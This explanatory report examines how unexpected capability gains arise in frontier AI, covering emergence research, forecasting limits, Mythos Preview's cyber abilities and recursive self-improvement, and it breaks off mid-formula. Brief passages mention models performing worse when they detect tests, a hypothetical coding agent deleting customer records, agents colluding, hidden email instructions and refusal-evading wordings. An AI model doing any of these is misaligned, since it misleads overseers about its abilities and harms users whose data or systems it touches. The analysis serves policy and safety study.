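# Regulating unexpected capability gains in AI systems: what rules would have to cover and whether they can be specified in advance

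## How AI systems gain abilities and what a rule about them needs

An unexpected capability gain is an ability or rate of improvement that an AI system's developer did not forecast. Capability here means what a competent person can get the system to do, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. Most such gains do no harm. Regulators worry about the few that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers, and about AI that helps to build better AI, which could make unexpected gains larger and more frequent. The rules they have considered mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Such rules are awkward to draft because a statute has to describe its subject beforehand, and these gains are ones the developers themselves did not foresee.

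### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models gain their abilities through an automatic procedure rather than line-by-line programming. Engineers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers (its weights), and the procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well against some objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, divides the work into stages, though they overlap in practice.

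Once developers have gathered and cleaned the data, pretraining begins. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Along the way, the network develops skills that nobody listed as goals, because they improve its predictions. For example, being able to add helps it predict the last line of a worked sum, and being able to track what a computer program does helps it complete the program.

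The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but is awkward to use. Developers refine it in post-training by training it on examples of the answers they want and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The score may come from people choosing the answer they prefer or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, so a finished model can often do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer.

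Then developers build a system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, including GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. Scaffolding is extra software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps. It turns the model into an agent that can search the web, write a program, run it and correct the errors.

New abilities can appear at any of these steps. For about a decade, most gains came from larger training runs. Since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power used while the model answers. A rule tied only to the initial training run would therefore miss part of what makes a current model capable.

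### Why developers have to test what they have made

Developers choose the data, objective and rewards used to train a model, but they do not specify its abilities one by one. They also cannot identify those abilities by inspecting the finished weights, because methods for explaining a network's inner workings remain unreliable. Even the objective captures only part of what developers want, since predicting the next word only partly overlaps with giving people accurate help. Developers therefore cannot always predict what a new model will do, so they test it.

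One example is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as performing well across the board and being "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". A blogger's 2026 digest of the announcement, which has the same title, attributes this skill to general improvements in reasoning and understanding code, with no training aimed at hacking.

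A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to measure what it can do in a certain area. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and on simulated attacks that take many steps. The institute's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, records continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the simulated attacks.

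A test score depends on the tester as well as the model. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do, and careless elicitation can understate or overstate the model's abilities. A model whose safety training makes it refuse hacking requests may fail a hacking test that it has the skill to pass. A tester who keeps adjusting the prompts on the same questions used for the final score may get a score that is too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, suggests keeping a few questions for exploration, using 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and leaving the remaining 20 to 30 per cent untouched until the end. It also recommends recording whether the model's safeguards were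 on.

Even with good elicitation, tests can understate what a model can do. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse on tests than in other settings. A high score is fairly good evidence that a model has an ability, provided it did not cheat, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

Testing also doesn't always come before use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it. Such a system is already doing real work, often with fewer restrictions than a public version and with permissions that no customer would get, such as reading the company's private code or launching training runs. Mythos Preview was largely in this position. Anthropic stated in a risk report that it used the system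 heavily for coding, data generation and other tasks, while certain customers had limited access and the general public had none. Outsiders depend on the company for information about an internal system, whereas users and journalists can report on a released one.

### The four parts of a rule

Any rule has to specify whom it covers, what triggers it, what it requires and who checks compliance. For example, a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour through a village covers drivers of motor vehicles, perhaps with an exception for ambulances. The trigger is the fact that, once established, makes the legal duty apply. Here, it is driving past the sign at the edge of the village. Drivers must then stay at or below 50, and the police check their speed with a radar gun.

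The village uses speed as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the danger it wants to prevent. The limit is over-inclusive because it catches harmless cases, such as a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road at dawn. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it misses some harmful cases, since a drowsy driver doing 45 past a school in fog complies with it. People put up with both errors because the limit is easy to enforce, and because drivers can see where the duty begins and check on the dashboard whether they are meeting it.

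AI developers cannot directly read off how skilled a half-trained model is at, for example, designing a pathogen. They have to test for the skill, and the results vary with the tester's effort. The skill may also change when somebody connects a new tool to the model. Release would be a much clearer trigger for a rule, but a duty that begins at release does not cover a model the company is using internally. Much of the disagreement over AI rules is about which proxy to use and how much error to tolerate.

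### The 2023 paper that set out the problem

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to set out the difficulty in full as a problem for regulators. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In a plain-language summary, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, three of them, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, acknowledged that readers might suspect a bias towards industry and called that suspicion healthy.

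The group defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They wrote "could have" rather than "have" because many of their precautions would have to start before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They did not think any model then in use had reached that point.

The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, both during development and after release. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computation, but some skills, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear abruptly, though some researchers dispute this reading. Nobody can test for every task a general-purpose model might perform. Abilities also keep growing after release. Users discovered that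 telling a model to think step by step improved its answers, customers could train a model further on their own data, and a model with a calculator and a search engine did much better than the same model without them.

They also describe two other problems. The first, the deployment safety problem, is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm, even when they know what it can do. Users find wordings that get around its refusals. Attackers can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will then follow. Whether persuasive writing is advertising or propaganda depends on circumstances the developer never sees.

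The proliferation problem arises because running a leading model costs far less than training one, which took tens of millions of dollars in 2023. Many more people could therefore misuse such a model than could build it. In February of that year, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later work suggested that the imitation fell short of the original.

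The three problems make one another worse. A developer cannot design safeguards against an ability it does not know about. It may also publish a model's weights, which it cannot take back, before anyone discovers a reason to keep them secret.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards that experts would keep revising, reporting duties that would let regulators see how models are being developed, and some means of enforcement. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what people intend, and outside experts would examine it too. The assessed risk would determine whether the developer could release the model freely, with restrictions, or not at all. After release, the developer would carry out lighter assessments, perhaps every three months. Enforcement might range from voluntary certification to fines to requiring a government licence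 to release a model, and possibly to develop one.

They acknowledged that premature rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology, burden safety research, or concentrate power in the few companies with a licence. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities.

The paper discussed in detail whom to cover, what to require and who should check, but it did not settle what should trigger the rule. Its authors wanted developers and regulators to be able to tell before training whether a planned model would fall under the rule, and they conceded that no rigorous method existed for predicting whether it would be dangerous. The simplest option they discussed was a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and they listed both its advantages and its faults. Some of them preferred to regulate any attempt to push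 general capabilities beyond the existing frontier, whether or not anyone could identify a danger. None claimed to have a definition precise enough for a statute.

### Why legislators took it up in 2026

The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and by the end of that year California and New York had enacted frontier AI laws. Anthropic (2026) then reported that Mythos Preview had made a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous frontier model. The company held the model back from general release while using it to help secure important software. Sceptics thought the alarm about the model was overdone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records one of their objections, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of security tests. Even if the sceptics were right about the size of the jump, a private company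 had decided by itself who would get access to the model.

Developers were meanwhile using their models to write code and help with AI research. By September 2026, there were bills in both the United States and Britain to ban AI far beyond human ability, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) described a planned American bill against self-improving AI.

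Each of these efforts has to settle what the rule must cover, since an ability may come from training or from a tool that someone adds later, and may appear in a system that the company never releases. Each also has to settle whether the rule's trigger can be written in advance, clearly enough for a developer to know when the duty has begun.

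## What makes a capability gain unexpected

A capability gain is unexpected only relative to someone's forecast, so a rule about such gains must specify whose forecast counts. People in AI use the word "surprise" for at least four situations. Sometimes an ability appears abruptly as developers build larger models. Sometimes an ability is within a model's reach from the start, but nobody notices until a user asks in the right way or connects the right tool. A model may also reach the overall level in some field that everyone expected, but months early. Finally, a system may do something unforeseen with abilities that everyone knew it had.

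Researchers use "emergence", the usual technical term, for several different claims. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes three: that some abilities improve sharply with scale, that models acquire abilities nobody specifically trained them for, and that they form internal models of the world. One of these can easily be true without the others. For example, a developer may train a model for a skill and still misjudge when it will appear, or may correctly predict how fast an untrained skill will improve.

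### Abilities that appear abruptly as models grow

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of test score against training compute, the line stays near random guessing and then turns sharply upwards. They collected dozens of examples from published results. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when their scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models' scores jumped at about 10²³ operations.

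One example of an unexpected gain comes from Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design as GPT-3, with roughly eight times the compute. PaLM scored above chance, so the design had not been what held GPT-3 back.

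Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, gave a deflationary explanation. Suppose that a model's chance of getting any one token right, *p*, rises smoothly as the model grows. If the correct answer is *L* tokens long, and the tester gives credit only when every token is right, the model's score is roughly *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*ᴸ. (This treats errors as independent of one another, which they are not, but the approximation reproduces the published curves quite well.) For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers are:

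| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The last column falls steadily, while the middle column looks like the sudden arrival of a skill. Raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.80 adds about 11 percentage points, and a further increase half that size adds 49. Small tests exaggerate the effect because they can miss low scores entirely. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true score of 0.001 would get nothing right about nine times in ten, and the tester would record that it lacked the ability.

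Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers, the jump became a gradual improvement with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities claimed by other researchers on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92 per cent appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough definition of success.

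The paper argues that the emergent abilities reported up to then in large language models were likely a product of how researchers had analysed the results. It is often cited as showing that emergence is an illusion, but it does not deny that these models can have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six of their tasks, they found that the probability smaller models assigned to the right answer was already rising with model size while their scores stayed near chance. But this did not let them predict the size at which scores would rise sharply, which is what a developer would want to know.

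Later work suggests that some jumps remain even when the scoring changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing badly, and the clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would see a sudden jump wherever a run happened to land in the upper cluster.

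Researchers found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5, after resetting part of it at random and retraining it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the runs of the half-billion-parameter version split into two groups, one that learned to answer in multiple-choice format and one that never did. The version three times larger learned it in every run.

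Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the jump itself in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of small models whose makers saved copies throughout training, with ten random seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability that a model gave to the correct next token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, an interval of at most 1,000 steps out of 143,000. Only one token had to be right, so the *p*ᴸ argument cannot explain this. The jump coincided with a change in attention, which is how a model weighs earlier tokens. When the researchers inserted the new attention pattern into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, but all ten models at each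 of the two largest sizes did.

The scoring method explains many of the famous jumps, and chance in training explains some of the rest. The evidence for the effect of chance comes from models thousands of times smaller than frontier models, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model ten times to see how the results vary. The effect may fade in larger models, as it did for these simple tasks. But the largest models may vary on harder abilities as the smallest Pythia model did on repeating a sequence. If so, a developer with one training run would not know beforehand which cluster of results its model would fall into.

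### Why a smooth curve can still be a jump for public safety

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. The finer measure is the better guide for studying how networks learn, but often not for protecting public safety, because many harms are all-or-nothing.

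The table above applies to attacks as well as sums. If breaking into a company's network takes ten steps, each of which must work, a model that manages each step half the time completes one attack in a thousand, and a model that manages each step 95 per cent of the time completes six in ten. The company goes from being practically safe from the model to being in serious trouble without a sudden change in any single step. If an attacker can try repeatedly, the model becomes dangerous at a lower success rate per step. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent for the weakest model in the table and 68 per cent for the middle one.

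One such case comes from tests of Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack from the AI Security Institute that requires completing a chain of steps. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model in the comparison failed all ten. A count of steps completed might have shown a more gradual difference, but the owner of a real network would care mostly about whether the attack finished.

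The point at which a capability becomes dangerous also depends on things outside the model. Epoch AI expected that wide access to abilities like those of Mythos Preview would force software makers to patch flaws much faster or else suffer many more successful attacks. The harm from a given level of skill therefore depends partly on how quickly they patch. A regulator who waited for a kink in the capability curve could miss the danger point, because the curve may have no kink there.

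### How well researchers can forecast a named ability

Whether an abrupt gain in ability surprises anyone depends on the available forecasts. A language model's overall error on ordinary text is quite predictable from its size and training data, but its scores on particular tasks are much less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39 per cent). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret, or rose suddenly at larger scales. Small differences in experimental set-up also changed the trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, followed a clean trend in one research group's set-up and an irregular one in another's, perhaps partly because the groups offered different numbers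 of answer choices.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had more success by forecasting something slightly different, the score a developer could attain with a given amount of pretraining compute after the usual post-training. Using data from thousands of models, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models would fall below at each amount of compute. They fitted this limit to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of 98 per cent. On a set of hard mathematics problems, newer models repeatedly scored above it because developers were getting better results from the same compute.

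This result is good for a company planning its budget but less reassuring for a regulator. A 98 per cent line excludes by design the few models that perform best for their compute, and a sudden advance would appear first among those models. The line also failed on mathematics, where methods were improving fastest.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, dropped the assumption that scores follow a particular curve and instead trained a neural network on the histories of publicly available models to predict how each model's scores would develop. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard curve, and it also worked on tasks and model families that were not in its training data. But a low average can hide the event a safety regulator fears, because a 60-point miss on one of the 66 tasks would add less than a point to it. *Forecasting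 Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) identifies a more basic limit: most such methods need either a family of models of different sizes or test scores that have already begun to rise. A developer therefore could not use them on a single new design that scores zero on the task it worries about.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) most directly tests whether abrupt gains in ability can be predicted. Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings and watched for a component that looks back one token, which a model needs before it can learn to continue repeated patterns. The time at which this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned to continue patterns (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect). It typically formed with 15 per cent of training still to go before the ability appeared. Howe then built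 an artificial language in which looking back one token was useful in itself. In all ten runs where the ability to continue patterns could not develop, this warning sign appeared anyway. A stricter sign, based on more of the mechanism, gave no false alarms.

Howe limits the claim to small models and to named abilities with a known precursor inside the network. Nobody has identified such a precursor for designing a pathogen or finding a novel way into a bank's computers. Developers instead look for precursors in behaviour. If a model can do an easier version of the dangerous task, they take precautions before training a stronger one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, listed what has to be true for this to work. The easier ability must be a prerequisite, testers must draw it out competently, and the gap before the dangerous ability must be wide enough for someone to notice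 and stop. They argued that developers could not yet justify assuming such a gap, because no method predicts whether there will be one or how large it will be.

A rule about abrupt abilities would therefore need someone to test models during training, at intervals shorter than the gap, using a measure fine enough to detect progress before the final score changes. It would also need a list of abilities to test for, because all of these forecasts concern tasks that someone named beforehand, and none would have given a developer reason to look for a skill that nobody had listed.

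### Abilities that people find after release

A skill may be missing from the list of a model's known capabilities simply because nobody tested for it. *AI governance challenges part 1*, by the European think tank CFG, compares testers to children on an Easter egg hunt who do not know how many eggs there are. Even 100 clean tests would not rule out lying, since a model that lied in 3 per cent of situations would have about a one in twenty chance of passing them all. After release, users continue the search at a scale no laboratory can match; ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

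In other cases, people add something to the model that increases its abilities. In *Position*, researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI call these improvements non-model gains because they do not come from a better base model (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026). They divide current non-model gains into those from extra computation while the model answers, those from software and adjustments built around the model, and those from assets that few people hold, such as classified data.

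Extra computation can make a small model perform like a much larger one. When researchers had a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produce many attempts at a problem and repeatedly combine them, it performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its high-effort setting. DeepSeek's V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These results show how large the gains can be, but such tests mostly cover mathematics and programming, so they are not evidence that the same methods work for dangerous tasks.

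Software built around a model has already mattered for security. Google's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger (a tool for stepping through a running program), was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to spy on computer networks. Anthropic had made both the model and the tool but had not designed them for this use. Building such a system costs very little compared with training a model, and once someone publishes the method, anyone can copy it.

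Gains from restricted assets are the hardest to judge. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. A government laboratory might see a similar effect from secret data on pathogens or undisclosed software flaws. Neither the developer nor an ordinary outside tester could measure it, because they do not have the data.

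Critics reply that the base model still sets the limit, and some evidence supports them. Big Sleep and most other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this, but argue that cheap improvements let many more people reach a level of capability once limited to the best-equipped, even if the best systems get no better. Such wider access is itself a serious concern for misuse.

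An unexpected gain usually surprises the developer, whose release tests amount to a forecast that users will not get much more out of the model than the testers did. Whether the developer deserves blame depends on timing. Better testing might have found the ability if the technique that produced the gain existed at release, but no test at release could have found it if somebody invented the technique a year later. Goemans and colleagues think developers can forecast the effect of extra computation fairly well, because it is starting to follow regular curves, and the effect of new software less well. For restricted assets, even the present level is difficult to establish.

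One proposal is to judge a developer's tests by asking what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, which is a question with a definite answer. A well-funded state and a teenager with a laptop would be assessed separately. But a regulator that examined only the model's weights would still miss gains from new techniques for using it, because the weights may be unchanged. The regulator would have to follow what people build, through public leaderboards, code repositories and reports from the companies that make the systems, and ask for new tests when a technique spreads.

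### Levels that arrive ahead of trend

A model can also surprise people by being better than expected at something people were already measuring. Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index, so that it could compare models that had taken different tests, and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Most of the tests measure exploit development, the process of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

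This explains much of the earlier disagreement over whether the two models were equally capable. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The difference became clear only when researchers used harder tests.

Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence for a jump in it is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws exceeded its 2025 level by 142 per cent in April 2026 and by 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free model use into the search, so people were also looking much harder. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools on it, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four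 false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, and that its practical advantage came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

The size of a jump also depends on what one plots it against. The AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview a "step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models, although he thought that this ability was itself a break. Epoch AI plots its trend line against calendar time, and the same model might look ordinary when plotted against size or compute. Calendar time matters more to a company that expects to be attacked, because attackers can act regardless of why the model came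 early.

This does not establish that Mythos Preview surprised Anthropic, because Epoch AI measured the distance from a line through public scores, and a company that watches its own training runs may have expected something quite different. Public forecasters also do not always underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted the best scores models would reach by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research. But on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, they expected 62 per cent and models reached 82.

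The forecast for FrontierMath was good partly because of when people answered. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median forecast among those who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model was already too low by the end of 2024, a year early, because o3 scored 24 per cent and the previous best was 2 per cent. People who answered later knew this and gave much higher forecasts. The same group gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" during 2025, which it did. This does little to show that the forecast was wrong, since events with a 30 per cent chance happen often. Still, it is uncomfortable that two of the underestimates concerned hacking and weapons.

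Specialists' forecasts can also fail quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes a forecast its author made in mid-January 2026 of the longest software task the best model would manage by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Her central estimate was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about five for a model released less than three months earlier, and she raised her estimate to over 100. The measurement was also becoming less precise, because the test had so few long tasks left that the interval around the 12 hours ran from 5 to 66. By the summer, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, she also believed that AI had disproved her prediction that it could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal,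 but when she checked, she found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed.

A statute might impose a duty on any model "more than six months ahead of trend". Someone would then have to define the trend by choosing a set of tests, a starting date and whether to measure against calendar time or compute. They would also have to replace the tests as they became too easy for new models. Mythos Preview would have qualified on Epoch AI's central estimate, but the interval around that estimate ran from 3 to 13 months, so Anthropic could have disputed it. The estimate also came out in June, two months after Anthropic had announced the model. AI that speeds up AI research would make such a rule even harder to apply, because past scores would predict later ones less accurately.

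A rule could instead compare a model with its developer's own forecast, which comes closer to what "unexpected" means. The developer would have to write down the forecast before training and include a range, much like the forecast in Planned Obsolescence. But a company could make its range so wide that no result would count as unexpected. A regulator could discourage this by scoring forecasts over time and penalising vague ones. Barnett and Thiergart observed in 2024 that no track record existed for forecasts of dangerous abilities, and worried that dangerous models might arrive before there had been enough generations of models to build one.

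### Unforeseen conduct with known abilities

A model can also surprise its developers without gaining any ability, by failing at a task it can normally do. Soon after ChatGPT's release, two researchers found that it gave absurd answers when they asked it to repeat certain terms. It answered "TheNitromeFan" with 128 and "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a definition of the word "distribute". Its developers knew that it could repeat words and would have predicted that it would repeat these. CFG discusses this case together with unexpected capabilities, but the two should be kept separate, because no improvement in measuring the model's skills would have revealed these failures.

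A chatbot that says "128" can do little damage, but the same gap between ability and behavior matters more for agents that act on their own. A company's coding agent, for example, may need the ability to delete files to do its job. If it one day deletes a customer's records to make an error message go away, every capability test the company ran may have been accurate, but its forecast of when the agent would use that ability was wrong. Forecasts can also fail when several agents work together, because agents that each behave well when tested alone may collude or get in one another's way, a risk that Goemans and colleagues also describe.

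Rare conduct is difficult to find before release because tests cover far fewer conversations than public use does. If a system misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about 99 times in 100, while a million conversations with the public will produce about ten cases. Users and bystanders are then the ones who discover the problem. Detecting it requires records of what systems did and what their operators had permitted and requested, along with some duty to report the cases that went wrong. A capability threshold would not detect it, because the incident does not change the system's measured abilities.

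## Self-improvement and how it differs from faster research

A developer can misjudge how fast its models will improve as well as what they can do. Misjudging the speed is more likely when the models do part of the research, because each better model may speed up work on the next. People call this self-improvement, but the term can mean anything from a programmer accepting a suggested line of code to an AI system building its successor without human supervision. A law that banned all of these would stop routine programming, but one that banned only unsupervised development might not apply until progress was already too fast to follow.

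### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
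3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

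If such a machine is possible, it could very likely design a better one. Whether an explosion follows depends on how much better each machine is than its designer and how much harder the next improvement is to find, and the argument leaves out both. If each improvement takes three times as much work as the last but makes the machines only twice as good at the work, progress continues but slows down.

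Good's argument also started from a machine that is better than people at everything. Companies now use AI that is much better than people at some research tasks and worse at others, so a feedback loop could begin long before any machine meets Good's definition.

### Four things that people call self-improvement

In the mildest case, AI is a research tool. A researcher decides what to do, gives the AI a small part of the work and checks the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes people using early chatbots this way, asking for a short piece of code and pasting it into a text editor.

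Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work that human researchers and engineers do to build better AI. The degree of automation ranges from an agent fixing one bug, to running an experiment somebody else designed, to taking a project from first idea to finished result. Anthropic compares this range to a career, in which new employees carry out assigned tasks and the most senior ones decide which problems are worth working on.

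Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, is a loop in which each improvement in AI leads to enough further improvement to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. Progress then speeds up even if nobody adds money, staff or chips.

In a loop without human direction, AI systems also choose what to work on and decide whether the results are good enough, so that each generation builds the next. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this and wrote that it had not yet reached that point. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the idea much more broadly, to include AI that creates better training data for the next model. They think this is plausibly already happening. A statute that used the term without defining it could therefore cover either something that does not exist or something that most leading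 developers do.

AI research at a company could become self-amplifying while people still direct it, if AI helped them so much that progress kept accelerating. Progress could also slow down with AI running the whole process alone, if the remaining problems became harder faster than the AI improved. Self-amplification leaves less time between models for testing and for outsiders to react. Removing human direction removes the people who might notice a fault. Anthropic worries that today's rare cases of misaligned behaviour could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

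### The condition for a self-amplifying loop

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study the economics of AI progress, framed the question around *r*, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality is the amount of useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far.

Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips never changes. When software quality doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But the remaining problems are harder. To double software quality again, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. Since the AI now works twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

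If *r* is 1.2, this factor is about 0.89 and progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.7, the factor is about 1.35 and progress slows down. Starting from a first doubling that takes six months, the numbers are:

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 20 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 87 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
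| Total time for ten doublings | 27 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. AI does all the research in every column, but progress accelerates only in the last, so complete automation is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

Taken literally, the last column is impossible, because it fits infinitely many doublings into about four and a half years. Genewein and colleagues regard sustained growth of this kind, called hyperbolic growth, as a strong assumption, since growth in real, finite systems usually flattens into an S-shaped curve well before that point. They also say nobody knows when the flattening would begin for AI research. It might come after two doublings or after ten, and ten would be enough to change a great deal.

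The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant, that twice as much AI labour produces twice as much research, and that each improvement takes effect at once. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, relaxes these assumptions. His "recursive reproduction number" is

R = χ*a* ÷ σ

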